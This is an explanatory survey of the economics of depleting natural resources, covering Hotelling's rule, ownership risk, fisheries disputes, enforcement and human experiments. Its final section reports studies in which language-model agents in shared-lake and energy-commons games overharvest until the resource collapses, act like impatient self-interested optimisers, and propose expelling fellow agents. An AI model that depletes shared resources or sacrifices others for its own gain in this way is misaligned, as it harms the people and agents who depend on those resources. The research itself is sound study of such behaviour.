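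Oil discoveries have also been larger than expected. In 1987, the US Geological Survey estimated at most a 5% chance that as much as 222 billion barrels remained to be discovered and developed. About twenty years later, Livernois calculated that the world had produced 478 billion barrels since 1988, and it still had more than 1,000 billion in proved reserves. He was surprised to find no research on how much such discoveries explain the path of prices.

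Technology has partly offset depletion. In Canadian asbestos mining, better methods alone would have raised productivity by 76% between 1953 and 1982, but poorer ore reduced the gain to 13%. The cost of finding natural gas in the United States rose by about 2.7% a year, and would have risen by about 22% without new technology. Livernois doubts that technical progress fully explains falling mineral prices, because such progress lowered costs in other industries at least as much. But new technology can also make poor deposits worth mining, which increases the usable stock and lowers the rent.

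Livernois simulated 100 periods of prices that followed Hotelling's rule, and added gradual technical progress, four unexpected increases in reserves and small random shocks. Someone who saw only the first 50 or 60 periods would have had trouble finding any sign of the rule.

*Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) works out what owners should do when they don't know how much the unexplored ground contains. If exploration were free and instantaneous, they would explore everything at once and then follow Hotelling's rule. Because exploration costs money, they explore in bursts and use up reserves in between. The smaller the unexplored area, the larger the reserves they want to hold, so large reserves don't always mean a resource is plentiful. The paper argues that unexpected discoveries explain why tests on past prices tend to reject the rule while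 tests on owners' expectations generally do not.

### Tests of the rent itself

Hotelling's rule is about the rent, which companies rarely reveal. Researchers usually estimate it by subtracting the cost of extracting one more unit from the price, but the difference may also include profits from market power, as it did for Canadian nickel. A single company, Inco, dominated the world market from the 1950s to the 1970s, and Stollery estimated that its rent rose fairly steadily from 1947 to 1974, much as the rule predicts. But the price also rose, and a monopolist that added a fixed percentage to its costs would have produced the same pattern. Gregory Ellis and Robert Halvorsen later found that most of the gap between price and cost came from market power. Robert Cairns put the part due to scarcity at no more than 5% of the metal's value. Known Canadian reserves were about 70 times yearly extraction,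 so owners had little reason to treat nickel as scarce.

Scott Farrow tested Hotelling's rule on the confidential monthly records of an underground mine from 1975 to 1981. Under the rule, the mine's rent should have grown at an interest rate, after allowing for other influences. His estimates of that rate were consistently negative. Denise Young's data on 14 Canadian copper mines did not fit the rule either.

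Slade and Henry Thille reanalysed Young's data in 1997, adjusting for risk. An asset that gains value when the rest of the economy does badly works like insurance, so investors will hold it for a lower return. If ore is such an asset, its rent may rise more slowly than the interest rate, or even fall, without violating the rule. With this adjustment, they could no longer reject the rule. They warned that the result did not confirm it, because their test would have been unlikely to detect a violation.

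The results most favourable to Hotelling's rule come from trees. Old-growth forests in the American Pacific Northwest are several hundred years old, so they are in practice an exhaustible resource. Logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut them, and the winning bid is a reasonable measure of the rent. Livernois, Thille and Xianqiang Zhang found in 2006 that the bids implied an interest rate of 8.6% a year, a believable δ for a private company. This test, too, was weak, because bids fluctuated so much. Livernois suggests that the rule did better here partly because estimates of the remaining timber probably changed little, whereas mining companies keep revising their estimates of their ore.

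Another test uses the value of reserves. If the rent has the same present value in every year, a reserve should be worth today's rent multiplied by the number of units in it. A field with a million barrels and a rent of $40 a barrel should sell for $40 million, whatever δ is. In 1985, Merton Miller and Charles Upton tested this prediction against the stock-market values of American oil and gas companies. They found that an extra dollar of rent added about 90 cents to the value of a barrel in the ground, which was close enough for them to accept the rule. With newer data, the figure fell to 50 cents. Morris Adelman found about the same in actual sales of oil reserves, and a study of gold reserves found 70 cents. Livernois therefore regards most tests based on expectations as failures too. *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* gives a more favourable reading.

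Graham Davis and Cairns offered a physical explanation for the 50-cent figure. An oil company cannot sell all of a field's oil whenever it likes, because reservoir pressure limits how fast the oil comes out. If output declines by 10% a year and the rent stays at $40, an owner with a δ of 10% values each barrel in the ground at $20 on average, and an owner with a δ of 5% values it at about $27. A low price for reserves may therefore reflect slow wells, impatient buyers or both.

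Livernois concludes that the rule has not significantly influenced mineral prices so far, although nothing in the price records contradicts it. Cairns goes further, arguing that mining companies don't consider scarcity at all when they decide how much to produce, because they are occupied with volatile markets, new technology and cost control. If he is right, δ still affects which mines they build, but changing it would have little effect on output from existing mines.

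### Insecure ownership as a higher discount rate

To see what a higher δ does, researchers need to compare owners who discount at different rates. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, compared countries with different risks that an investor will lose an asset to confiscation, theft or arbitrary courts. In their model, a 10% yearly chance of losing everything raises an investor's discount rate from 5% to nearly 17%.

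Bohn and Deacon first measured how countries' investment rates varied with type of government and political violence, after allowing for economic conditions. They combined the political factors into an index of ownership risk, then compared it with the use of oil and forests. Because they based the index on investment, they could settle its form before they looked at the resource data, and so could not tailor it to the result.

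Countries with riskier ownership had less forest, as expected if impatience speeds up depletion. But they also explored for oil and pumped it more slowly. Bohn and Deacon attribute the difference to the cost of capital, as in Farzin's model. Clearing a forest takes mostly labour, while an oil field needs expensive equipment before it produces any oil. The final version, Bohn and Deacon (2000), also reports that ownership risk slows resource use in some circumstances. More secure ownership in poor countries would then protect forests but bring more oil to market, which they called a mixed blessing for the climate.

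Open access probably doesn't explain the oil result, because companies racing for a shared field would pump faster. It could explain the forest result. Where courts are weak, a landowner may fell her trees because she discounts the future heavily, or because her neighbours will take them if she doesn't. The oil result has other possible explanations. Fighting can stop drilling even if nobody's discount rate changes, and a government that scares off foreign engineers may have both low investment and idle oil fields.

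Insecure ownership and shared access can also occur together. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* models several firms that use the same stock without knowing which of them will lose access. The risk of being excluded gives each firm a reason to take more now, but the chance that its rivals will be excluded gives it a reason to leave more for later. The model was a response to mixed evidence on whether ownership risk speeds up extraction.

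The form of ownership can affect extraction even when the risk of losing an asset does not change. On the Fort Berthold reservation in North Dakota, past policies left a patchwork of private, government and jointly owned land above the Bakken shale, a large oil formation. Parker and Leonard, in *Private Versus Government Ownership of Natural Resources*, compared parcels there during the fracking boom of 2005 to 2015. Private ownership led to more oil production than government ownership, except on private parcels smaller than 5 acres and jointly owned parcels smaller than 63 acres. A driller has to reach agreement with more owners when land is split into small pieces, so low output from small parcels could be mistaken for patience on the owners' part.

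### The dispute over the most profitable fish stock

In 2007, Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn challenged Clark's pessimism about private owners in a study in *Science*. They analysed two tuna populations in the western and central Pacific and two Australian species, the northern tiger prawn and the slow-growing orange roughy. In all four fisheries, the stock effect made the most profitable stock larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield. According to Munro and Sumaila, Grafton and his colleagues also dismissed the threat of extinction, even at high discount rates.

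The study used models of each fishery to calculate what would be most profitable, and did not observe a sole owner making the choice. If the calculation is right, open access can explain why such stocks are often smaller than the most profitable size, but a sole owner's impatience cannot. *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (University of Washington, 2007) explains that Grafton and his co-authors hoped the prospect of higher profits would reduce fishers' opposition to smaller catches while a stock recovers. Fishers who discount heavily may still find the wait too long.

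Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, considered extinction a real danger and discussed ways to identify, fishery by fishery, where private ownership would be unsafe. They were replying to "optimists" who thought the danger purely theoretical and saw no effective limit to how far governments could safely privatize fisheries.

Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered in a comment with the same title, *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, that nobody can presume that a private owner would exterminate a fish population. They wrote that the most profitable stock may exceed the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield, even if the fish grow very slowly and the discount rate δ is much higher than their growth rate. They also objected that a target stock size does not determine who should own the stock.

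Their technical objection concerned the catch equation h = qE^α·x^β, where E is fishing effort and x is the number of fish. Clark's side had allowed β to be below 1 but kept α at 1, while Grafton's side had let both exponents vary.

In their reply, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) accepted the more general equation and derived the condition described earlier, that extinction can be optimal only if α + β is 1 or less. The comment focused on one fishery from the 2007 study, and the comment's own estimates for that fishery added up to exactly 1. In their own account of the exchange, Munro and Sumaila point out that dropping the assumption α = 1 therefore made extinction easier to justify. With α at 1, the sum could be 1 only in the extreme case where β is zero and scarce fish cost no more to catch than abundant ones.

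The two sides' main claims are compatible. Suppose α and β are both one half and growth is logistic, with an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 5% and a discount rate (δ) of 10%. If catching 2.5% of the stock in a year costs 45% of what the fish sell for, the owner should keep more than half the carrying capacity, K, because at half of K, leaving one more fish reduces the cost of catching the others enough to give her a return of about 11%. If the same catch costs only 12.5% of what the fish sell for, the return on leaving a fish is never above 7.5%, and she should run the stock down towards zero. Since r and δ are the same in both cases, the difference is due to the cost of fishing.

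Which case applies depends on what fishing costs when hardly any fish are left. Most data come from larger stocks, and an exponent that fits those data well may be wrong for the last few shoals. Direct evidence on Clark's prediction is also scarce because wild fish rarely have a single secure owner. *Economics of species extinction* notes that economists have studied resource management extensively but paid relatively little attention to extinction.

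### Orange roughy

Orange roughy resembles the species in Clark's theory. It can live for more than 100 years and does not breed until it is 25 to 30 years old. It also gathers in dense groups, often over underwater mountains, where trawlers can easily catch it. *The Irish Orange Roughy Fishery* (Foley, van Rensburg and Armstrong) describes how quickly boats depleted it. The world catch peaked at 91,500 tonnes in 1990 and had fallen to about 25,000 tonnes by 2001, partly because New Zealand had set quotas. Namibia's catch fell from 18,000 tonnes in 1997 to 1,600 tonnes in 2000. Most of these fisheries reduced the stock to less than a fifth of its original size, some of them within five to ten years.

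A fish stock can decline steeply even under good management. Under Clark and Munro's investment rule, the owner of an untouched stock should begin by fishing it down quickly. Hilborn and colleagues interpret the decline in New Zealand as a planned reduction of this kind. They consider most stocks there sustainably managed and the fishery close to its economic optimum. Other researchers are less confident, because boats had kept catches up by moving to newly discovered gatherings of fish, and the total catch could therefore stay high while separate populations disappeared.

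The Irish orange roughy fishery began in 2001 with open access and no quota, so no owner was planning a reduction. The government offered grants of up to 40% of the eligible cost of new vessels. Landings peaked in 2002, and by 2005 the fishery had largely closed. Fuel became more expensive, and the price of the fish fell from €3,138 a tonne in 2001 to €1,285 in 2003 as the catch flooded the market.

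Foley and colleagues fitted Gordon and Schaefer's open-access model to the fishery with and without the grants. Their data were limited, partly because crews may have misreported catches after quotas began in 2003. The results suggest that deep-water trawling would have been unprofitable without the grants.

A subsidy lowers the stock at which boats in an open-access fishery stop fishing. In the hypothetical whale example, a subsidy that cuts hunting costs by a fifth lowers that stock from 20,000 to 16,000, however patient the whalers are.

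### Whales and buffalo

Blue whales had no owner either. In the 1930–31 season, whalers from several countries killed nearly 30,000 of them in the Antarctic. The whaling nations agreed on a combined yearly quota in the mid-1940s, but at first they did not divide it among countries or companies. The season ended for everyone when the total catch reached the limit, so a crew that spared a whale left it for a competitor.

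The quota also treated one blue whale as equal to two fin whales instead of limiting each species separately. Fleets that depended on fin whales for their income could therefore keep killing any blue whale they met. By the time the whaling nations banned blue whale hunting in the Antarctic in the mid-1960s, less than 1% of the original population was left.

The catch records cannot show whether the companies were as impatient as the owner in Clark's model, because patient companies competing for the same catch would also have had no reason to hold back.

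The American buffalo nearly disappeared under similar conditions. Copeland and Taylor's *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (2009) cites evidence that foreign demand for hides made the slaughter worse. Many people could hunt buffalo with efficient methods, and the Great Plains were too large to police.

### When regulation fails

Governments can limit access to a resource, but people may ignore the limits. In Copeland and Taylor's model, the government limits how much time each person may spend harvesting. Someone who cheats harvests full time, and permanently loses the right to harvest if an inspector catches her. This loss lies in the future, so it deters patient people more than impatient ones.

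Let z be the yearly rate at which inspectors detect a cheat, ρ the rate of pure time preference and θ the yearly risk of death. Copeland and Taylor define the government's enforcement power as

1 + z/(ρ + θ)

If enforcement power is 5, the government has to let people harvest for at least a fifth of their time, because stricter limits would make cheating worthwhile.

For example, suppose z is 20%, ρ is 2% and θ is 3%, which gives an enforcement power of 5. If everybody fished full time, they would fish at three times the level that wipes out the stock. The government can limit each person to a fifth of her time, which holds fishing at 60% of the extinction level and leaves a stock of 40% of K. If ρ is 17% instead, enforcement power is only 2, and even the strictest limit that people will obey allows fishing at one and a half times the extinction level. Boats then fish until no profit is left,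 as they would with no limit.

Impatience can therefore lead to open access, so the two are hard to separate in data. An impatient government wants a smaller stock and so needs less restraint from fishers, which makes control easier. But in Copeland and Taylor's model, enough impatience always makes control impossible.

Copeland and Taylor call a country a Hardin economy if it can never control access to the resource. The name comes from Garrett Hardin, who popularized the phrase "tragedy of the commons". An Ostrom economy, named after the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, can enforce some limits when the price of the resource is high, but never the best ones. A Clark economy can enforce the best limits if the price is high enough.

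At low prices, all three kinds of economy have open access. A high price helps because it makes the right to harvest more valuable, so people have more to lose by cheating. In Gordon's analysis, by contrast, a higher price only reduces the number of fish, and this is still true in a Hardin economy.

Two fisheries on the west coast of Canada show the importance of enforcement. In the late 1970s, export demand and better harvesting methods put pressure on both geoduck (a large clam) and abalone (a sea snail), and the authorities introduced individual quotas for both. Abalone live in shallow water along remote shores, where poachers can reach them easily. Illegal fishing continued, the stock collapsed, and the authorities closed the fishery in 1990. The geoduck fishery did well, although geoducks mature slowly. They are harder to poach because they live as deep as 300 feet and harvesting them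 takes divers with air hoses and high-pressure water jets. The geoduck industry also pays for much of the monitoring.

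## Experiments on impatience and resource use among people

Researchers can rarely tell from catch and price records whether an owner is impatient, has rivals or has misjudged the stock. Some have therefore tested how patient individual fishers are and compared the results with how they fish. Others have paid people to run an imaginary mine or fishery in which the experimenter sets the discount rate, δ.

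### Patience and fishing methods

In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) tested Brazilian fishermen who earned most or all of their income from open-access fishing grounds. One experiment measured cooperation by letting each fisherman pay into a common fund, and another measured patience. Fishermen who were more cooperative or more patient in the experiments exploited the fishing grounds less. Impatient fishermen tended to use nets with a finer mesh, which catch young fish that would have been worth more later.

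In Gordon's theory, patience makes no difference under open access. Javaid, Kulesz and colleagues (2016), in *Time Preferences and Natural Resource Extraction Behavior*, describe the Brazilian case as a weak form of private property rather than open access. If they are right, a fisherman could expect to catch some of the fish he spared, so patience would matter to him for much the same reason as it does to a sole owner.

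Johnson and Saunders (2014), in *Time preferences and the management of coral reef fisheries*, found no link between fishers' patience and the gear they used on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Bonaire. They asked 153 fishers and 197 professional divers to choose between a smaller sum soon and 50 florins later (about $29, or roughly a day's income), and paid each person according to one of their choices. On average, fishers valued money at 82% of its face value when they had to wait another two weeks for it, and divers at 91%. Traps, spearguns, gill nets and beach seines generally do more harm than hooks and lines, but fishers who used them were not measurably less patient.

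More patient divers, who benefit when fishing stops, were more supportive of marine reserves, but patience made no difference among fishers, who lose the most from reserves. Fishers on Curaçao who were present-biased, meaning that they discounted a two-week delay more heavily when it began sooner, scored about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale of support for reserves, though this estimate is based on fewer than 20 people.

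Javaid and colleagues found the opposite relationship in Zanzibar. They gave 240 fishers a similar test and analysed the 188 who answered consistently. Present-biased fishers earned about 36% less per hour of fishing than others, after allowing for differences such as age, education and type of boat. Patience itself had no clear relationship with hourly income.

Javaid and colleagues explain this with Farzin's argument about the cost of capital. Good gear costs money now and pays off later, so an impatient fisher buys less of it and catches less. Only 160 of the fishers could estimate what they had spent on gear, but the more patient among them had spent more. Patient fishers also did better on a memory test, so the results may partly reflect differences in ability.

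The Brazilian and Zanzibari results could both be right. Mesh size determines which fish a net takes, while income per hour depends heavily on skill and equipment. A fisher with better gear may also work fewer hours, so he does not necessarily deplete the stock faster just because he earns more per hour.

### Need for cash and distrust of researchers

A person's choice between money now and money later depends on more than patience. Five fishers and one diver told Johnson and Saunders that they had based their choice on the price of a case of beer, 36 to 38 florins. Fishers with bank accounts chose to wait more often, perhaps because they needed cash less urgently.

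Poverty may also cause impatience. In a laboratory experiment, Haushofer and Fehr (2019), *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*, randomly gave participants different starting sums, had them work for more, and then raised or cut some people's incomes. Losing income made people discount the future more. A shrinking fish stock could likewise make the people who depend on it more impatient, and researchers would then find impatient fishers on depleted grounds even if impatience had not caused the depletion.

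Even a patient person will take the early payment if she doubts that the researcher will return with the money. Johnson and Saunders reduced this problem by paying nobody on the day of the interview and having everyone collect the money later from the same office, whichever payment they had chosen. In Zanzibar, half of the choices included a same-day payment, so some of the fishers who appeared present-biased may instead have doubted that they would be paid later.

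### Hotelling's rule in the laboratory

Experimenters can set a discount rate by paying interest on what participants earn early in a game. They can also end the game at random, since the risk of losing later earnings works like a discount rate. In *Nonrenewable Resources, Strategic Behavior and the Hotelling Rule*, van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans (2011) used interest instead, because people differ in their attitudes to risk and often misjudge random events.

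In an experiment in Amsterdam, 136 participants, mostly students, each received a stock of 280 units to sell over six periods at 10% interest per period. Extraction was free, and selling more in a period lowered the price. Each participant was a monopolist and would have earned the most by selling 57 units in the first period and gradually reducing sales to 35 in the last.

Participants practised the game 26 times on average. After that, 87% earned more than they would have by selling about the same amount every period, and the median participant earned within 4% of the maximum. On average, participants sold about 2% too much in the first five periods. Ignoring interest and selling equal amounts would have reduced revenue by less than 1%, but van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans subtracted a fixed cost from earnings, which made small differences matter more.

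The same people then played in pairs, with both players selling into one market. Some had 170 units each and others had 480. Those with small stocks sold about as much in the early periods as they would have if both players had calculated perfectly. Those with large stocks sold too much early on, although they faced the same 10% interest rate.

The table gives average total sales for pairs with large stocks. The other two columns give what each pair would sell if both players planned perfectly, each taking the other's plan as given.

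| Period | Perfect planning at 10% interest | Actual sales | Perfect planning at 18% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 192 | 192 |
| 2 | 173 | 179 | 182 |
| 3 | 165 | 170 | 170 |
| 4 | 157 | 158 | 156 |
| 5 | 148 | 142 | 140 |
| 6 | 138 | 117 | 120 |

An economist who saw only the sales and assumed that the players planned perfectly would conclude that they discounted at about 18%. Van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans attribute the early sales to inattention instead. For each extra unit they had left, players with small stocks sold 0.43 more units in that period, close to the 0.37 that perfect planning required. Players with large stocks sold only 0.19 more, when they should have sold 0.33. They apparently thought less about how much they had left, even though they had handled the problem well as monopolists.

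Stronger competition could also explain some of the early sales. If the players had ignored their own influence on the price, they would have started by selling 207 units. But inattention would help explain why mineral prices have not followed Hotelling's rule, since many mine owners have reserves that will last for decades. Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because the part of the price due to scarcity rose in the experiment even when stocks were large.

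### A fishery run by one person

In *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009) removed rivals and discounting. Each of 121 participants made at most 100 decisions in managing a stock with logistic growth, a carrying capacity (K) of 1,000 units and an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 150% per period. Harvesting was free. Later harvests counted as much as early ones, so the discount rate (δ) was zero. The instructions did not mention fish, in case sympathy for them affected participants' decisions.

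The best plan was to reduce the stock to 500 immediately, take the yearly growth of 375 at each decision after that, and harvest everything at the last one. Some participants could use a tool that calculated how much the stock would grow after any harvest. Some saw the exact size of the stock, while others saw a figure that could be up to 25% too high or too low.

| What participants had | Stock left after first harvest (best: 500) | Share of the largest possible total harvest |
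|---|---|---|
| Growth tool and exact stock | 653 | 87% |
| Growth tool and inexact stock | 670 | 73% |
| Exact stock only | 842 | 66% |
| Inexact stock only | 932 | 40% |

Most of the losses came from misunderstanding how the stock grew or not knowing its size. Half of the participants with the least information took almost nothing for most of the game. They kept the stock near 1,000, where it hardly grows, perhaps because they assumed that a larger stock always grows faster. Under Clark's formula for a stock that costs nothing to harvest, leaving 932 units would imply a discount rate of about −130%.

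Others harvested too much. Three participants who had the growth tool and inexact stock figures wiped out the stock within 19 decisions, apparently by accident. They had tried to take slightly less than the reported stock, but the true stock was smaller. Someone who saw only their harvests might think they were very impatient owners, although emptying the full stock at the start would have earned them less than 3% of the maximum payment.

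With the growth tool, participants were about as likely to keep too few units as too many. Hey and colleagues note that overharvesting is more common in most other experiments of this kind, and suggest that starting with a full stock and controlling the harvest directly may have made their participants more cautious. Misunderstanding growth can therefore lead a manager either to deplete the stock or to leave fish she could safely catch.

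### Distrust of other users

When several people share a stock, each person's harvest also depends on what she expects the others to do. Javaid and colleagues had the Zanzibar fishers play a game in groups of six. Fishers kept what they took from a common stock and split the value of the remainder equally. Half of the groups, chosen at random, had to wait 14 days to receive the money for the remainder.

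When that payment was delayed, the most patient fishers took about 21 units more per round than the least patient, compared with an average of 75. This is the opposite of what we would expect if impatience led people to take more. When all payments came at once, patience made no difference.

A purely selfish player in this game would take as much as possible, no matter how patient she was, because she would receive only a sixth of the value of anything she left. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a sole owner would behave. Javaid and colleagues suggest that the patient fishers, who did better on the memory test, may also have been better at predicting what others would do.

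*Temporal dilemma, time preferences and natural resource extraction* reports that delay can affect how people harvest. In some rounds, players could choose a destructive method. Fewer players always avoided it in groups with a time delay than in groups without one. When players could not choose their method, the delay did not change how much effort they put into harvesting.

Such a delay affects trust as well as patience. In other experiments, people expected others to cooperate less when the benefits came later, and this made them cooperate less themselves.

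But distrust does not always ruin a shared stock. *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game* describes pairs who harvested a regrowing stock in continuous time. Different pairs settled at different stock sizes, and players who followed simple rules of thumb left about as much stock as the best outcome that self-interested players could sustain would have left. Aggressive strategies depended on the stock's starting size, as the best plan did in some models of a sole owner.

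### From two weeks to several decades

The discount rates from field tests are far too high to apply to decades. Fishers in Zanzibar valued money received two weeks later at 63% of its face value on average. At that rate, they would value money received a year later at about six millionths of its face value, and nobody who discounted everything that heavily would buy a net. The tests may still rank people by patience, but the rates they produce can't serve as the δ to compare with a fish stock's growth rate.

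Johnson and Saunders cite two earlier studies that asked fishers about future profits under different fishery rules. Fishers in the Irish Sea gave later profits a weight of about 0.7, and boat skippers in Ghana gave them a weight of 0.43. These weights correspond to yearly discount rates of about 43% and 133%. Such questions are closer to real decisions about a fishery, but the profits were hypothetical, so the fishers lost nothing by answering carelessly.

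The laboratory games have a different limitation. Participants in Amsterdam earned an average of €29 in two and a half hours, and those who managed the imaginary fishery earned €11 in about an hour. They were paid at the end of the session, so a period in the game required no real waiting. The games can show whether people understand interest and growth and what mistakes they make, but not whether a fishing company would give up ten years of income to let a stock recover, or whether its creditors would allow it.

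Neither laboratory study varied the discount rate. Van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans changed the size of the stock, and Hey and colleagues changed what participants knew about it. A direct test of Clark's result would let all participants harvest the same slow-growing stock at no cost, and pay some of them an interest rate below the stock's intrinsic growth rate and others a rate above it.

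## Tests of AI agents that harvest a stock or choose between now and later

Experimenters can set the patience of an agent trained by reinforcement learning through its discount factor, γ, which they can't do with a person. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no such setting when they act as agents, so researchers infer their patience from their choices.

### Algorithms that manage a fishery alone

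Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a fishery with a single owner and logistic growth. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is 0.4 per step and the carrying capacity, K, is 10 units. The stock starts at carrying capacity, random shocks push it up or down, and each run lasts 500 steps. A catch of h units earns 2h − 0.1h², so each extra unit caught in a step is worth slightly less than the one before. No agent can take more than 1.5 units per step, one and a half times the maximum sustainable yield.

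One agent looks only at current profit, as if γ were zero. It takes 1.5 units every step and empties the stock in about fifteen steps. Until then it earns more than an owner who follows the best plan. Afterwards it harvests only what random shocks restore and earns about a sixth as much.

The best plan uses a γ of 0.95. Because the agent harvests once per step, the discount rate is 1/0.95 − 1, or 5.3% per step, slightly above the continuous-time figure of 5.1%. This is far below the growth rate r, so the owner should keep a substantial stock, about 43% of K by Clark's formula if there are no shocks. Running the stock down to nothing would be optimal only if γ were below 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

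One of the other agents always took 0.5 units, and the rest had to learn how to fish. Because the fixed-catch agent's profit is easy to calculate, Rawat's figures for lost profit can be converted into shares of the best plan's profit.

| Agent | Profit lost over 500 steps | Share of the best plan's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates r and K, knows prices and costs | 14 | 98.5% |
| Estimates r, K, prices and costs | 15 | 98.4% |
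| Q-learning | 275 | 71% |
| Always takes 0.5 units | 447 | 52% |
| Genetic algorithm | 706 | 24% |
| Looks only at current profit | 753 | 19% |

The two best learners started with the correct form of the growth equation and only had to estimate its parameters. Q-learning had no equation. It keeps a table of how much reward each catch has led to at each stock size, and 500 steps were too few to fill in the table well. The genetic algorithm bred new harvest rules from old ones, but every rule was a fixed catch, and it compared rules by their profit in a single step. In some runs it settled on a catch that wiped out the fish.

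Rawat tested no values of γ between zero and 0.95, so the simulation only compares a fairly patient owner with one who ignores the future. Testing Clark's threshold would require agents with values closer to 0.71, both above and below it.

### Language models that share a lake

Most harvesting tests of language models have several models share one stock. The best-known is GovSim, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five copies of the same model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock never recovers. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month forever, which is 10 tons per model.

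Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean river water but keep the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model and counted how often the resource lasted twelve months.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
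| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |

Eight other models in the main results never reached twelve months, and all averaged fewer than two. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced the results, including the advantage of larger models.

Impatience is a poor explanation for these collapses because the fish multiply so fast. If a sole owner leaves one fish, she has two next month, so she gains by leaving it whenever γ is above 0.5 per month. An owner with a lower γ would prefer $1 today to $4,000 a year from now. Even if the more patient owner knew that the game ended after month 12, she would have reason to keep the lake full until that month, and would empty it then.

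An agent needs more patience when it has rivals. Suppose the five agents agree to take 10 tons each, and any cheating ends the agreement for good. A cheat can take the remaining 60 tons while the others take their 40. Keeping the agreement is worth 10/(1 − γ) tons, which is more than 60 if γ is above 0.83. An agent just below that threshold is still extremely impatient, valuing a payment a year away at about 11% of its face value.

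An agent that expects the others to empty the lake next month should take every fish now, even if it is perfectly patient (γ = 1). Each fish it leaves becomes two, of which it can hope to get a fifth, so it gives up one fish now for 0.4 of a fish later. Selfish agents may reason this way when they know which month is the last, because each can foresee that the others will take everything then and so has a reason to act earlier.

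Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) showed in *Kant-Q* that a lake's fish stock can collapse without impatience. They rebuilt the GovSim fishery for simple reinforcement learners, with the discount factor γ fixed at 0.9. The best policy that all five agents could share was to take 10 tons each from a full lake, which made the stock last all twelve months and gave each agent 120 tons. But when each agent learned separately, treating the others as part of the environment, they asked for 48 tons each on average. The lake was empty after one month, and each agent had 20 tons.

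Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewarded agents for the group's average catch instead of their own. When these agents tried a random action 10% of the time during training, they saved the lake and caught 113 tons each on average, though they shared the catch unequally. When they did so 50% of the time, they ended up catching only about 2 tons each in a year. The discount factor was the same throughout.

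Language models may also fail to work out what their catch will do to next month's stock. Piatti and colleagues improved survival by asking agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which includes the exact catch above which the resource will shrink, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. The prompt doesn't make next month matter more to the models, so it shouldn't help much if they simply give it little or no weight. Some of the improvement could also come from models taking the prompt as a hint about how they ought to behave.

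Conversation also helped, reducing overuse by 21%. Adding a newcomer told to maximize its own profit lowered GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%. Both results are to be expected if the main difficulty is getting five agents to hold back together.

### Lakes with too few fish

Newer models have faced harder versions of the game. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), each of five agents needed 7 units of fish per round. An agent that fell short drew on its savings and starved when they ran out. In some runs the agents could write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. A law could cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

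Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. The table pools the results for all eight and shows the share of runs that completed twelve rounds without anyone starving. Expelling a member did not count as starvation.

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
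| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |
| Too little, with extended reasoning | not tested | 27.5% |
| Too little, with one agent deciding on laws | not tested | 15.0% |
| Too little, with 100 units in a common treasury | not tested | 27.5% |

The improvement from 52.5% to 75.0% could be due to chance, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With plenty of fish and no laws, 72.5% of runs reached the last round with at least one agent left, so agents sometimes starved even though the lake survived.

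When fish are scarcest, the lake holds 56 units and can supply 28 a round, which is enough for only four of the five agents, so the group must lose a member or live off savings. The agents often proposed expelling a named member but passed only 1.6% of such laws. When Rehm replayed one law to voters in different forms, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the member to be expelled and 55% if the expulsion was put off until a future crisis. All eleven successes with extended reasoning involved expelling someone, but with the treasury, all five agents remained in ten of the eleven successes.

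More patience would not remove this conflict, because an agent that cares a great deal about round 12 may still vote against a law that expels it in round 3.

The best evidence of impatience comes from *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of a model share an energy reserve that regrows logistically, like Clark's whales, instead of doubling. Each copy has to maintain its own electricity service, and can store energy privately, reduce its demand, contribute to the reserve or draw on it. The agents can't talk to each other or see what the others took earlier.

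GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when the demand left for it to cover did not exceed its maximum regrowth per round. When demand was 20% higher, all three ran it down. Over the first twelve rounds they requested between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum regrowth. Within five to seven rounds the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it regrows fastest, which worsened later service.

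Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this with two calculated benchmarks. In one, a planner maximizes the value of service to the whole group, and in the other, each user maximizes the value of its own service. With a γ of 0.95, both the planner and the self-interested users sustain the reserve. The models behaved more like self-interested users with a lower γ, and the researchers say they resemble "impatient optimisers".

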